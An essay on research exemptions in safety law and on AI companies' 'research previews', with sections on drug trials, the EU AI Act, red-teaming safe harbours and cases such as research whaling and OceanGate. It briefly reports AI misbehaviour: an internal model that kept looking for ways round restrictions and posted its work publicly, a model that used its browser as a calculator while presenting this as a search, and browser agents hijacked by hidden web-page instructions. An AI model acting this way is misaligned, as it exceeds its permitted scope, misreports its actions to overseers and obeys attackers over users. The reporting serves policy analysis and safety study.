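# Research Exemptions and AI Research Previews: Testing New Systems on the Public

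## What a research exemption is, and what AI companies mean by a research preview

A research exemption is a rule that frees research or testing from some or all of the duties that apply to finished products. Safety law has many such exemptions, which let drug companies give unapproved medicines to patients in trials, aircraft builders fly prototypes, and technology firms drive experimental cars on public roads. Some new laws on artificial intelligence (AI) also contain them. AI companies often release unfinished systems to the public as "research previews". This is a name the companies choose, not an exemption written by legislators, though the two terms are easy to confuse.

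### Why safety law makes room for testing

Laws on dangerous products usually require sellers to show that a product is safe before they sell it. But some of the evidence comes only from use. Although animal studies reveal a good deal about whether a drug is toxic, eventually a person has to take it, and accept the risk, before anyone has shown it to be safe. A rule without exceptions would forbid the tests that approval depends on.

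Under US law, a company may not ship a drug across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for marketing. A company that wants to send an unapproved drug to trial doctors in several states must therefore "seek an exemption from that legal requirement", in the words of the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*. To get one, it files an IND containing its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plan. In return for the exemption, the company must commit to having an ethics board review the study and to obtaining the subjects' informed consent, meaning agreement they give freely after learning the purpose, the risks and their right to withdraw. It then waits 30 days while the FDA checks for unreasonable risks.

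The same difficulty arises outside medicine. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when there is too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, met this definition, but a new bridge of a known design would not. Simulation and laboratory work reduce the uncertainty, but some of it remains until people use the technology, so introducing it into society amounts to an experiment even if nobody calls it one. Van de Poel links this to a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a writer on technology policy. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows how it will affect society, but by the time its effects are clear, it is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel favours introducing a technology gradually,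 while someone monitors its effects and makes corrections. This approach supports both testing in public and doing so in small steps.

AI developers make a version of this argument. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic let 1,000 subscribers try an extension that allowed its model, Claude, to click and type in their web browsers. Outsiders can hijack such a tool by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. Anthropic had tried 29 kinds of attack before the release, but it could not test for attacks nobody had thought of yet. Anthropic wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that "internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse."

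### Exclusions, conditions and labels

Arguments about testing tend to run together three different things, two of them legal and one not.

A scope exclusion places an activity entirely outside a law, without imposing other conditions in place of the usual duties. For example, restaurant hygiene rules do not apply to someone cooking dinner for their family at home, who has no lighter version of the rules to follow and no inspector to notify.

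A conditional exemption holds only while the person using it keeps to stated terms. The IND works this way, and so does a provisional driving licence in Britain, which involves far less paperwork. Learners have not shown that they can drive safely, yet they may drive on public roads at any hour if they have a provisional licence, a supervisor and "L" plates on the car. The UK government's *Driving lessons and learning to drive* lists further limits for motorways. According to the companion page, *Practising with family or friends*, an unpaid supervisor must be over 21 and have held a full licence for three years, and a learner who drives without proper supervision risks a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points.

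A company's "research preview" label is neither of these, and it has no legal effect of its own. It is like a café's "soft opening" sign, which tells customers to expect slow service and a short menu but doesn't exempt the café from hygiene rules. To decide whether a law covers a release, a regulator has to look at what the company did and how the law defines its terms.

A contract can still give the label some legal effect between the company and its customers. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, class anything offered on an "alpha, preview, early access, or beta basis" as Beta Services. OpenAI offers these "as-is" for testing and evaluation. It disclaims all warranties for them, "except to the extent prohibited by law", and excludes them from any promise to cover a customer's legal claims. Calling a product a "preview" therefore moves some risk from the company to the user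 under these terms, but the terms cannot waive a statute or bind someone who never accepted them.

### Asking about purpose, or asking about exposure

Legislators who want to exempt testing can define the exemption by the activity's purpose or by who it could hurt.

US drug rules include a purpose test, though the system mostly works in other ways. The University of California, San Francisco tells its researchers that they can study a drug already lawfully on sale without an investigational new drug application (IND) if the study meets a list of conditions. One is that the investigators do not intend to report the study to the FDA in support of a new use for the drug. If two studies meet every other condition, one may still need an IND while the other does not, because of what the investigators plan to do with the results.

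Purpose tests are short to write and keep regulators out of university laboratories, but people can have two purposes at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* (2026) describes "testing unpolished versions with early users" as one step in building products, citing Claude Code, a programming tool that went from research preview to billion-dollar product in six months. There is no reason to doubt that Anthropic both learned from those early users and meant to sell to them, which made the preview both research and business. The main IND procedure avoids this problem because sponsors must file and wait whether the FDA classes their application as commercial or non-commercial.

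An exposure test is based on who an experiment could expose to harm, regardless of the researchers' motive. In human infection studies, doctors deliberately give volunteers a disease, and the obvious danger to everyone else is that a volunteer will pass it on. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that researchers can reduce this danger to near zero by following strict laboratory procedures and isolating participants while they are contagious, though this places a real burden on the participants. A regulator can check whether researchers took these precautions much more easily than it can check why they wanted the data.

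Exposure tests are hard to apply because someone must predict where the harm could spread. The routes are fairly well known for an infection, but they may not be for software that acts on the open internet, so a regulator could approve a test that looks contained but isn't.

### Volunteers and bystanders

Exposure to a test matters most for bystanders, the people who never agreed to take part. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, notes that trial participants are told about the risks and may refuse them, while US research regulations set no specific limits on the risks a study may impose on non-participants and do not require their consent. Even in low-risk studies, a sensor that a participant wears to record sound, pictures or location may also pick up people nearby. These people do not meet the legal definition of a human subject, so an ethics board may never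 consider them, according to *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research*.

AI products can produce the same arrangement. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company began offering a beta version of Claude that joins video calls as a visible participant and takes notes. The customer signed up for the beta, but the other people on the call may not have, although they can at least see that Claude is there. Someone who receives an email that an AI agent sent by mistake does not have even that notice. A learner driver's "L" plate warns other people on the road, whereas a "research preview" label usually appears on the user's own screen.

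Van de Poel gives two reasons why asking everyone for consent fails for new technology. First, often nobody can list all the people it will affect, and even if somebody could, a consent rule would let any one of them veto the technology, however large the benefit to the rest. Second, it may be impossible to inform people adequately, since the risks of an experimental technology are partly unknown. Steel adds that every driver imposes a tiny risk of death on each pedestrian along the route, yet no pedestrian has a right to be asked first. A strict consent rule would make nearly all research impossible, since most trials inconvenience somebody, even if they only take up parking spaces.

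One reply is to limit the risk to bystanders instead of requiring their consent. Steel cites an ethics report on proposed infection trials with the Zika virus, which accepted risks to third parties only if researchers could bring them near zero. Steel argues instead that communities already give permission collectively, through the laws of a legitimate state, and that researchers who follow those laws have it. This argument is most persuasive where a legislature has considered a kind of test and set terms for it, and weaker where the legislature exempted "research" with a university laboratory in mind and a company then tests on millions of people.

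### The vocabulary of previews

ChatGPT is the best-known research preview. OpenAI (2022) introduced it "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", and made it free during the preview. In January 2025 the company also used the term for Operator, an agent that filled in forms and ordered groceries through its own web browser. *Introducing Operator* (2025) defines a research preview in passing as one that "has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback". In a companion post on the underlying model, OpenAI tied the release to its "iterative deployment strategy", in which feedback from real use helps to refine the safety measures.

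Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* describes research previews as "earlier in development" and more likely to change significantly, and betas as "stable enough for regular use". Some features never move past these stages, and the company removes some that do not work out. The definitions are based on how finished a product is, not how much damage it could do. Even a feature stable enough for regular use could do a lot of damage. For example, one of the betas in Anthropic's notes for November 2026 lets customers link their bank, credit card and investment accounts to Claude.

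Google has changed what it means by "preview". In October 2024, Google's *Experimental models* used "experimental" and "preview" almost interchangeably. It described these models as "not for production use", meaning that developers should not build working products on them, but "available for all users". By October 2026, Google had separated the terms. Experimental models, released "to gather feedback", are still typically unsuitable for production. A preview model "may be used for production", usually with billing switched on, and Google promises at least two weeks' notice before retiring it. Models with "preview" in their technical names include an agent that runs code and browses the web.

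All of these previews were open to anyone who met a simple requirement, such as having an account, paying for a subscription or living in an eligible country. The 2025 browser pilot was only partly open, with a waiting list and a request for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical.

A second kind of research preview, in which the company picks the users, became prominent in 2026. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, to a group of large technology and finance firms and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* calls this a "gated research preview", and so does *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the announcement by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that it would carry the model. Anthropic charged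 for the model but committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it opened the programme to about 150 more organisations, which first had to meet security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

OpenAI called a similar arrangement a "limited preview". *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026) announced that a "small group of trusted partners" would get the model first. The US government had requested this and received the partners' names. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. It accepted this as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default because, it argued, the arrangement keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

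"Preview" now covers two nearly opposite situations. Operator was a preview because it made mistakes, while access to Mythos Preview was restricted because it worked so well. Anthropic wrote that general release would require safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Restricting access doesn't confine the risk to the chosen users, though. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the software of most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Those people stand to benefit if the partners find the vulnerabilities first, and to be harmed if the model leaks or a partner misuses it. Nobody asked for their consent, and asking so many people would not have been practical.

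### Where the disagreement lies

Some argue that developers need freedom to test AI systems on the public, because they can find some faults only by letting people use a system, and applying product law in full would stop them from looking. Critics of the companies answer that the research label is a way to avoid rules, since it lets a firm offer the public a commercial product while disclaiming the duties that go with one. Others would allow testing on the public only under a permit, with an authority approving each test beforehand and limiting who may be exposed.

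Much of this dispute is about values, but two of the questions are factual: what the law exempts, and whom the tests put at risk. If AI laws exempt only work that stays inside the laboratory, a company gains little by calling a public release "research", and the charge that it is avoiding the law is much weaker. The charge is serious if the laws exempt testing on the public without conditions. A permit system would be hard to justify if the only people at risk were informed volunteers who could stop at any time, but much easier to justify if tests of AI systems regularly harm people who had no part in them.

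## The case for releasing and testing AI under research terms

OpenAI makes the fullest argument for letting the public use unfinished AI in its defense of iterative deployment, its practice of learning from each release. University researchers and independent safety testers also want more legal freedom, but for different reasons, and some of their requests would not expose anyone to a new system.

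### Learning from release

OpenAI traces iterative deployment to GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* set out a staged release because the company feared malicious uses of the full model. It published a small version first and the full one nine months later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry "misplaced" but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes this account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the iterative philosophy, and that many safety experts appreciated the caution given what was known at the time. If he is right, the strategy began when OpenAI held back its strongest model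 while it watched how people used weaker ones.

The argument depends on the belief that AI will progress gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, to arrive in a single jump. It therefore made sense to treat each weak system with exaggerated caution, as practice for AGI. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and it reasons that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

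Much of what developers learn from deployment is about how people behave. OpenAI opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, and about two years later *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. It concluded that OpenAI had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. Anthropic reasoned similarly about its browser pilot. Before the release, it ran 123 test attacks on Claude, and even with new defences, 11.2% of them succeeded when Claude acted without asking for confirmation. Anthropic wanted to use what it learned from the pilot to bring that figure much closer to zero before a wider release.

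OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued in 2023 for releasing models early, while they are still weak, because a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". A company that kept its models private until they were very powerful would force the public to make all of those adjustments at once. Altman likewise wrote in 2026 that society needs time to contend with each level of capability in turn, though he added that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. On the company's tenth anniversary, OpenAI's *Ten years* counted iterative deployment among the company's best decisions and called it the industry standard.

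It was easier to believe in 2023 that the stakes were low. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already accepted, in its account of its safety thinking, that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits. It might then test the model in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs. By OpenAI's reasoning, the case for early public release weakens as models become more capable.

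### How many people have to use it

Even if developers learn things from use that they cannot learn from tests, that doesn't mean they need millions of users. One of OpenAI's best recent examples of learning from use involved only its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it, which OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. It then restored limited access.

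OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment. It does show that real use reveals faults that tests miss, but finding them didn't require the public. Having few users also didn't keep everything inside the company. In one incident, the model posted its work on a public website.

The rarer a fault is, the more conversations it takes to find. If a fault occurs independently in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will therefore probably appear within 3,000, which Anthropic's 1,000 pilot users would reach after three conversations each. Finding a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations, with the same probability, takes about 30 million, which only a mass product can supply.

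This is the best argument for large releases, but if a rare fault is also severe, a company that discovers it through mass use will have harmed someone in the process. The calculation also assumes that somebody is checking the conversations and that early users resemble later ones. Early users may differ, because people who join a waiting list for an experimental tool probably know more about its risks than the average customer, and criminals have little reason to study a product with 1,000 users. A small pilot could therefore miss attacks that would begin only once the product was popular.

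OpenAI has since built a partial substitute for releasing a model to learn how it behaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations that software had stripped of identifying details, deleted the old model's reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new replies and compared these rates with the rates after release. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

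When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only some of the 20 types. On those, the replays were right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, little better than chance. The replays would also have exposed "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 was released. In this behaviour, the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It was the only new kind of misalignment the team found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied.

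Other results were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay unchanged from the previous model. They also predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. In the meantime, a small pilot could catch some of the faults that replays miss. A fault that occurs 35.2 times per 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of appearing within about 8,500 replies, which 1,000 users could generate in little more than a week.

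According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, so adversarial testing is still necessary for rare and severe faults. The method also needs a stock of real conversations, which OpenAI has only because so many people already use ChatGPT. Outsiders can partly make up for this with public data. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. But Anthropic could have learned little from old chats about how a hostile web page attacks an agent in a browser. Replays reduce how much a company has to learn from the public about the next version of a familiar product, but they help much less with a new kind of product.

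Society needs time to adapt to AI, and people can't get used to something they have never seen. This supports wide release but not an exemption from safety rules, since people can adapt just as well to a product that follows them. The argument that public testing reveals faults supports starting small and expanding after checks, as Anthropic planned to do with its browser extension. OpenAI, by contrast, opened ChatGPT to everyone at once.

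### Publishing a model with a paper

University researchers, by contrast, may fall outside the exemptions even though most people would readily call their work research. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that the big machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models with their papers. They argue that this ordinary practice may bring a project under the EU's AI Act.

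Suppose a university team builds a system that ranks job applicants, a use that the Act treats as high-risk. The science exemption protects the team's work in its own laboratory as long as science is the only purpose. If a company joins the project hoping for a product, that protection becomes doubtful. The team then uploads the system to GitHub or Hugging Face, websites where developers share code and models. On Wernick and Meding's reading, the exemption covers putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and a free download can count as the latter. The team could reply that publication is part of research, and the conferences' own guidance would support that. But the upload arguably falls outside a dictionary definition of research as systematic investigation.

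The separate exemption for product research lasts only until the system reaches the market, so the upload that created the problem also ends the exemption. This may apply to the whole project, even if a corporate partner intended to comply before selling anything. An open-source licence doesn't help, because the exemption for open-source software excludes high-risk systems. Trying the system on real applicants before publishing wouldn't have avoided the issue either. Tests of high-risk systems outside the laboratory have their own conditions, such as a written testing plan, unless they take place in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial scheme.

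General-purpose models have their own research exemptions, but some appear only in the Act's recitals, the explanatory preamble that has no binding force. The Act has no research exemption for the practices it prohibits, so Wernick and Meding think even in-house work on them could create liability. A team that falls under the high-risk rules must manage risks and keep records for the whole life of the system, including after publication, and could be fined up to €15 million for breaking some of those rules. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million.

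The best objection is that the Act only covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university giving away a model isn't engaged in commerce. The European Commission's guide to EU product rules says officials should judge this case by case, considering factors such as how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions. It excludes occasional supply by charities and hobbyists, though a non-profit body can still count as commercial. Wernick and Meding read "commercial activity" broadly enough to include professional work. That seems too broad for a doctoral student's single upload, but more plausible for a laboratory that regularly releases models with a corporate partner. They rely on the Act's wording rather than any fine, which is better evidence that the law is unclear than that it applies.

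Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the Act, or to issue an authoritative interpretation, so that researchers know they are free to publish. Until then, they advise researchers to share a bare model rather than a working system with a user interface, to state that it is for scientific research and not for high-risk uses, and to require anyone who downloads it to agree to those terms. The terms could have some legal effect, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its provider's intended purpose. But they warn companies against relying on such disclaimers for commercial products, so their proposals would help a doctoral student far more than a company with a research preview.

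### Protecting people who test from outside

Independent safety testers usually have to provoke a system into misbehaving, and companies' terms of service often forbid that. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, says the leading companies' terms in effect threaten such researchers with bans or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules won't be penalised for it.

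*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the proposal behind the letter, calls for a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits, but companies could still stop their work by closing their accounts. Under the technical one, companies would guarantee continued access to researchers who follow their guidelines. Without that guarantee, honest researchers avoid weaknesses that criminals continue to exploit. Researchers and criminals are hard to tell apart because both may type the same things. The proposal therefore suggests having someone review researchers in advance, or at least review suspensions that look unfair.

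People who look for security holes in ordinary software have more protection than people who research AI safety. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that research on AI safety and trustworthiness has nothing comparable. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce racist advice hasn't broken into anything, so protections written for hackers may not apply.

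Companies have given outside researchers some protection and access. OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 proposal and extended its own safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. At that time, Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a security company, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other firms can choose to adopt. It helps researchers only where a company has done so. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine its models and safeguards from a secure site within the company. These groups should see far more than an outsider with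 an ordinary account, but OpenAI chose which groups to admit.

Sometimes the obstacle to testing is criminal law, which no company can waive. In Britain it is a crime to make a sexual image of a child, even to test whether an AI model will produce one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. The exemption would be conditional and limited to a very narrow group.

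None of these measures requires a company to release anything, so someone could support all of them and still oppose research previews. A safe harbour covers tests on systems the public can already use, and embedded assessors work inside the company.

### What delay has cost Europe

Supporters of lighter rules also point to what Europeans miss when companies hold products back. The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI of 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

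Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's figures were the highest, at about 26% and 15%. But the EU had to wait only once for a model while it ranked as the most capable in the world. The web version of that model, Claude 3 Opus, arrived 71 days late, though developers in the EU could build on the model from the first day. The UK never had to wait for a top-ranked model.

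Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found no public release that a company delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies have become more commercial and better at compliance, or that regulators have made the rules clearer. By then, other barriers mattered more. Companies were offering some models only to selected organisations, and US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, one of which had been widely available.

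GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found to regulation. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute (2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*) that policymakers should take such delays into account when they design AI rules. That seems fair, though the figures have limits. Companies have an obvious reason to blame regulators in public, and GovAI had to rely on public sources. A count of releases also gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model, and it doesn't measure what Europeans lost by waiting or what they gained in privacy.

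GovAI mostly blames the delays on data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and regulators could not yet enforce them. A broader research exemption in the AI Act would have done little to reduce the delays in this study.

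The gap between the EU and the UK is more revealing because their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes it to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Meta's behaviour fits this explanation. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta withheld multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU but planned to release them in the UK. It suggested that the problem was how long EU regulators took to interpret the rules. Quicker answers from regulators might have prevented many of the delays without exempting anyone, and Wernick and Meding also want a clear answer for researchers.

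## The case that the research label is used to avoid rules

The vagueness that worries university researchers could be useful to a company with good lawyers. If nobody can say exactly where research ends, the company can call a project research for as long as that costs less than complying with the rules. Critics complain that the label saves money and stays within the wording of the law, but leaves people without protection that legislators meant them to have. They can make this argument without showing that anyone is lying about wanting to learn.

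### Avoision

Legal scholars call this kind of conduct "avoision", a blend of avoidance, which is lawful, and evasion, which isn't. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply the idea to the EU AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They count conduct as avoision if it follows the letter of the law, goes against its intent, and makes economic sense, for example because it is cheaper than complying. In one of their examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

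The AI Act gives companies a reason to look for such gaps. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines can reach 7% of a company's global revenue. A company therefore gains by escaping the duties only if it can do so without breaking the rules outright.

One possible way to avoid the rules is the exemption for systems and models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. The wording does not clearly exclude commercial research, and Yew and colleagues describe three ways to exploit it.

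First, a company can claim the exemption without making its research open to others. It might publish nothing, leave out the code and documentation others need to repeat the work, or publish results that only a firm with its own hardware and engineers could use. The Act doesn't require publication for the exemption, but some scholars argue that a company that keeps its results private has no fair claim to a privilege meant for science.

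A company could also use research to accumulate talent and patents. Many AI researchers want open-ended projects and academic esteem, so a company that presents product work as research can attract people who might otherwise join a start-up or a university. It can then patent what they find, creating a "patent thicket" of overlapping claims that keeps competitors out. Once it dominates the field, it can afford to comply and start selling. This would defeat the Act's aim of a level playing field, but it is the least convincing of the three routes because companies already accumulate talent and patents without an exemption.

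The remaining way to avoid the rules is to let research leak into products. The same team often works on both, and datasets released only for research have ended up in commercial systems, sometimes intentionally. A company could do work under the exemption, knowing that some of it would probably reach a product, and deliberately avoid finding out whether it did. The product would still have to meet the Act's rules when it went on sale, but by then it might be hard to establish how the data or the model was produced. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether anyone must check a trained model's compliance all the way back to its origin, and conclude that this would be practically impossible. If they are right, leakage is the most plausible way to avoid the rules.

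These claims are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that avoision under the Act has been little documented so far, so they argue from older cases in other fields. They add that courts have yet to interpret the Act and may close some of these routes, and that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation.

### Mixed research and tests "in the wild"

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, raised a related problem while the Act was still a proposal. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), which announced a seminar on her work, Colonna argues that the drafters ignored how complex research has become. One project may now involve several disciplines, with public and private organisations working together. This makes regulatory arbitrage possible, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under the lightest available rules. Either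 kind of organisation could use the exemption "as a shield to avoid compliance".

When a hospital, a university and a start-up build a diagnostic tool together, it isn't obvious whose purpose determines whether the research exemption applies. HealthManagement's *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that EU law has no single definition of scientific research that would settle this. It is also unclear how the exemption applies to a system that a developer first intended for practical use and later redirected entirely to research.

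Wernick and Meding consider the same kind of mixed project but fear the opposite result, that the university will fall under rules it never expected. Both fears can be justified, because an unclear rule favours the partner more willing to take a legal risk, which is more likely to be a company with a legal department than a doctoral student.

The worry is greatest when the research takes place among the public. Yew and colleagues quote an earlier warning that providers of high-risk or even prohibited systems could claim to be "merely doing 'in-the-wild' experiments" while in fact developing or using those systems. The final Act reduces this risk for high-risk systems by setting conditions for testing them outside the laboratory.

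### Japan's research whaling

Yew and colleagues cite Japanese whaling as one precedent. It led to a court case about how to tell whether a programme labelled as research is really for research.

The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. But the 1946 treaty it administers lets any member government give its own nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan objected to the moratorium, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme the following season. Over 18 years its whalers killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. In 2005 Japan launched a larger programme, JARPA II, with annual targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Its aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track changes in the structure of whale stocks, and improve the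 management of minke whales. Australia took Japan to court in 2010.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), Australia asked the International Court of Justice to define scientific research by four criteria, including peer review and the use of lethal methods only when nothing else would work. The judges replied that these criteria described well-conceived research rather than research as such, and offered no definition of their own. They also set aside the private motives of Japanese officials. They considered first whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives", and Japan lost on the second point.

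The treaty allowed Japan to sell the meat, and the Court accepted that using the proceeds to fund research did not disqualify the programme. But Japan could not raise money for the research by killing more whales than its scientific aims justified.

Japan's target for minke whales in its second Antarctic research whaling programme was about double the target in the last years of the first, although the two programmes had much the same subjects, aims and methods. By Japan's own calculations, its targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to provide the information it wanted. The International Court of Justice found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.

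The whalers then missed most of the targets. They killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and they took 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan did not change its aims or targets, but said the smaller catch could still give meaningful results, which suggested that the targets had been too high. JARPA II also had no end date. After its whalers had killed about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives.

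The Court held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. It did so even though it found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met the treaty's procedural requirements, such as submitting its plan for scientific review.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* called the majority's reasoning "seriously flawed". The majority had accepted that JARPA II's activities were scientific research and, in Yusuf's view, had also recognised that the programme was not commercial, so he thought it made little sense to say that the permits were not for research. He also thought that reviewing a research plan was a job for the Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee. To avoid judging the science, the majority had measured the programme only against Japan's own aims. That test is easier for non-scientists to apply, but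 it lets a sponsor defend a larger programme by announcing more ambitious aims.

### How OceanGate's passengers became "mission specialists"

OceanGate was an American company that took paying customers on deep-sea dives. In June 2023 its submersible Titan imploded on the way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how the company had presented its customers as researchers for more than a decade before the implosion.

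In the United States, a submersible that carries even one paying passenger must meet the safety rules for small passenger vessels. The Coast Guard won't certify one to go below 150 feet, roughly the limit for rescue divers, and OceanGate wanted to go much deeper. An "oceanographic research vessel" is exempt from most of these rules and has no depth limit. Its operator needs only a letter from the local Coast Guard officer, though the people it carries as scientific personnel must be aboard only to do research or to teach or study the science of oceans and lakes. The Coast Guard's investigators called this status "essentially an exemption from any USCG oversight".

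OceanGate got a letter for its first submersible, Antipodes, in the Seattle area in 2010, and another in San Francisco the next year. In 2012 the Miami office at first refused because the company was taking money from passengers for pilot training, then issued a letter that allowed only students on accredited oceanography courses. OceanGate couldn't run its business on those terms, so it went back to San Francisco. When officers there objected that two investors on a planned dive were passengers for hire, a co-founder replied that the expedition would support two non-profits, one of them OceanGate's own foundation.

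OceanGate called its customers, who paid between $7,500 and $40,000 each, "citizen scientists". Rush later changed the term to "mission specialists", borrowed from the space industry, and the company began to route some of their payments through its foundation. None of this changed their legal status, because under US law anyone who pays for the trip is a passenger for hire. When asked whether the mission specialists on a 2016 expedition were scientists, one former OceanGate director answered, "No…they were paying passengers."

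OceanGate's second submersible, Cyclops I, operated for three years without a letter before it received one in 2018. For Titan, the company never applied for research status. It did not register the vessel anywhere and ran the Titanic dives in international waters, where no binding international safety standards applied to a craft of that kind. It still used the language of research, but many mission specialists did little or no scientific work, and the U.S. Coast Guard found no significant scientific data from the 2022 expedition. On the last dive, OceanGate did not fit the bottle for collecting water samples. The company also tried to have Titan counted as part of a university's scientific expedition to avoid Canadian import taxes.

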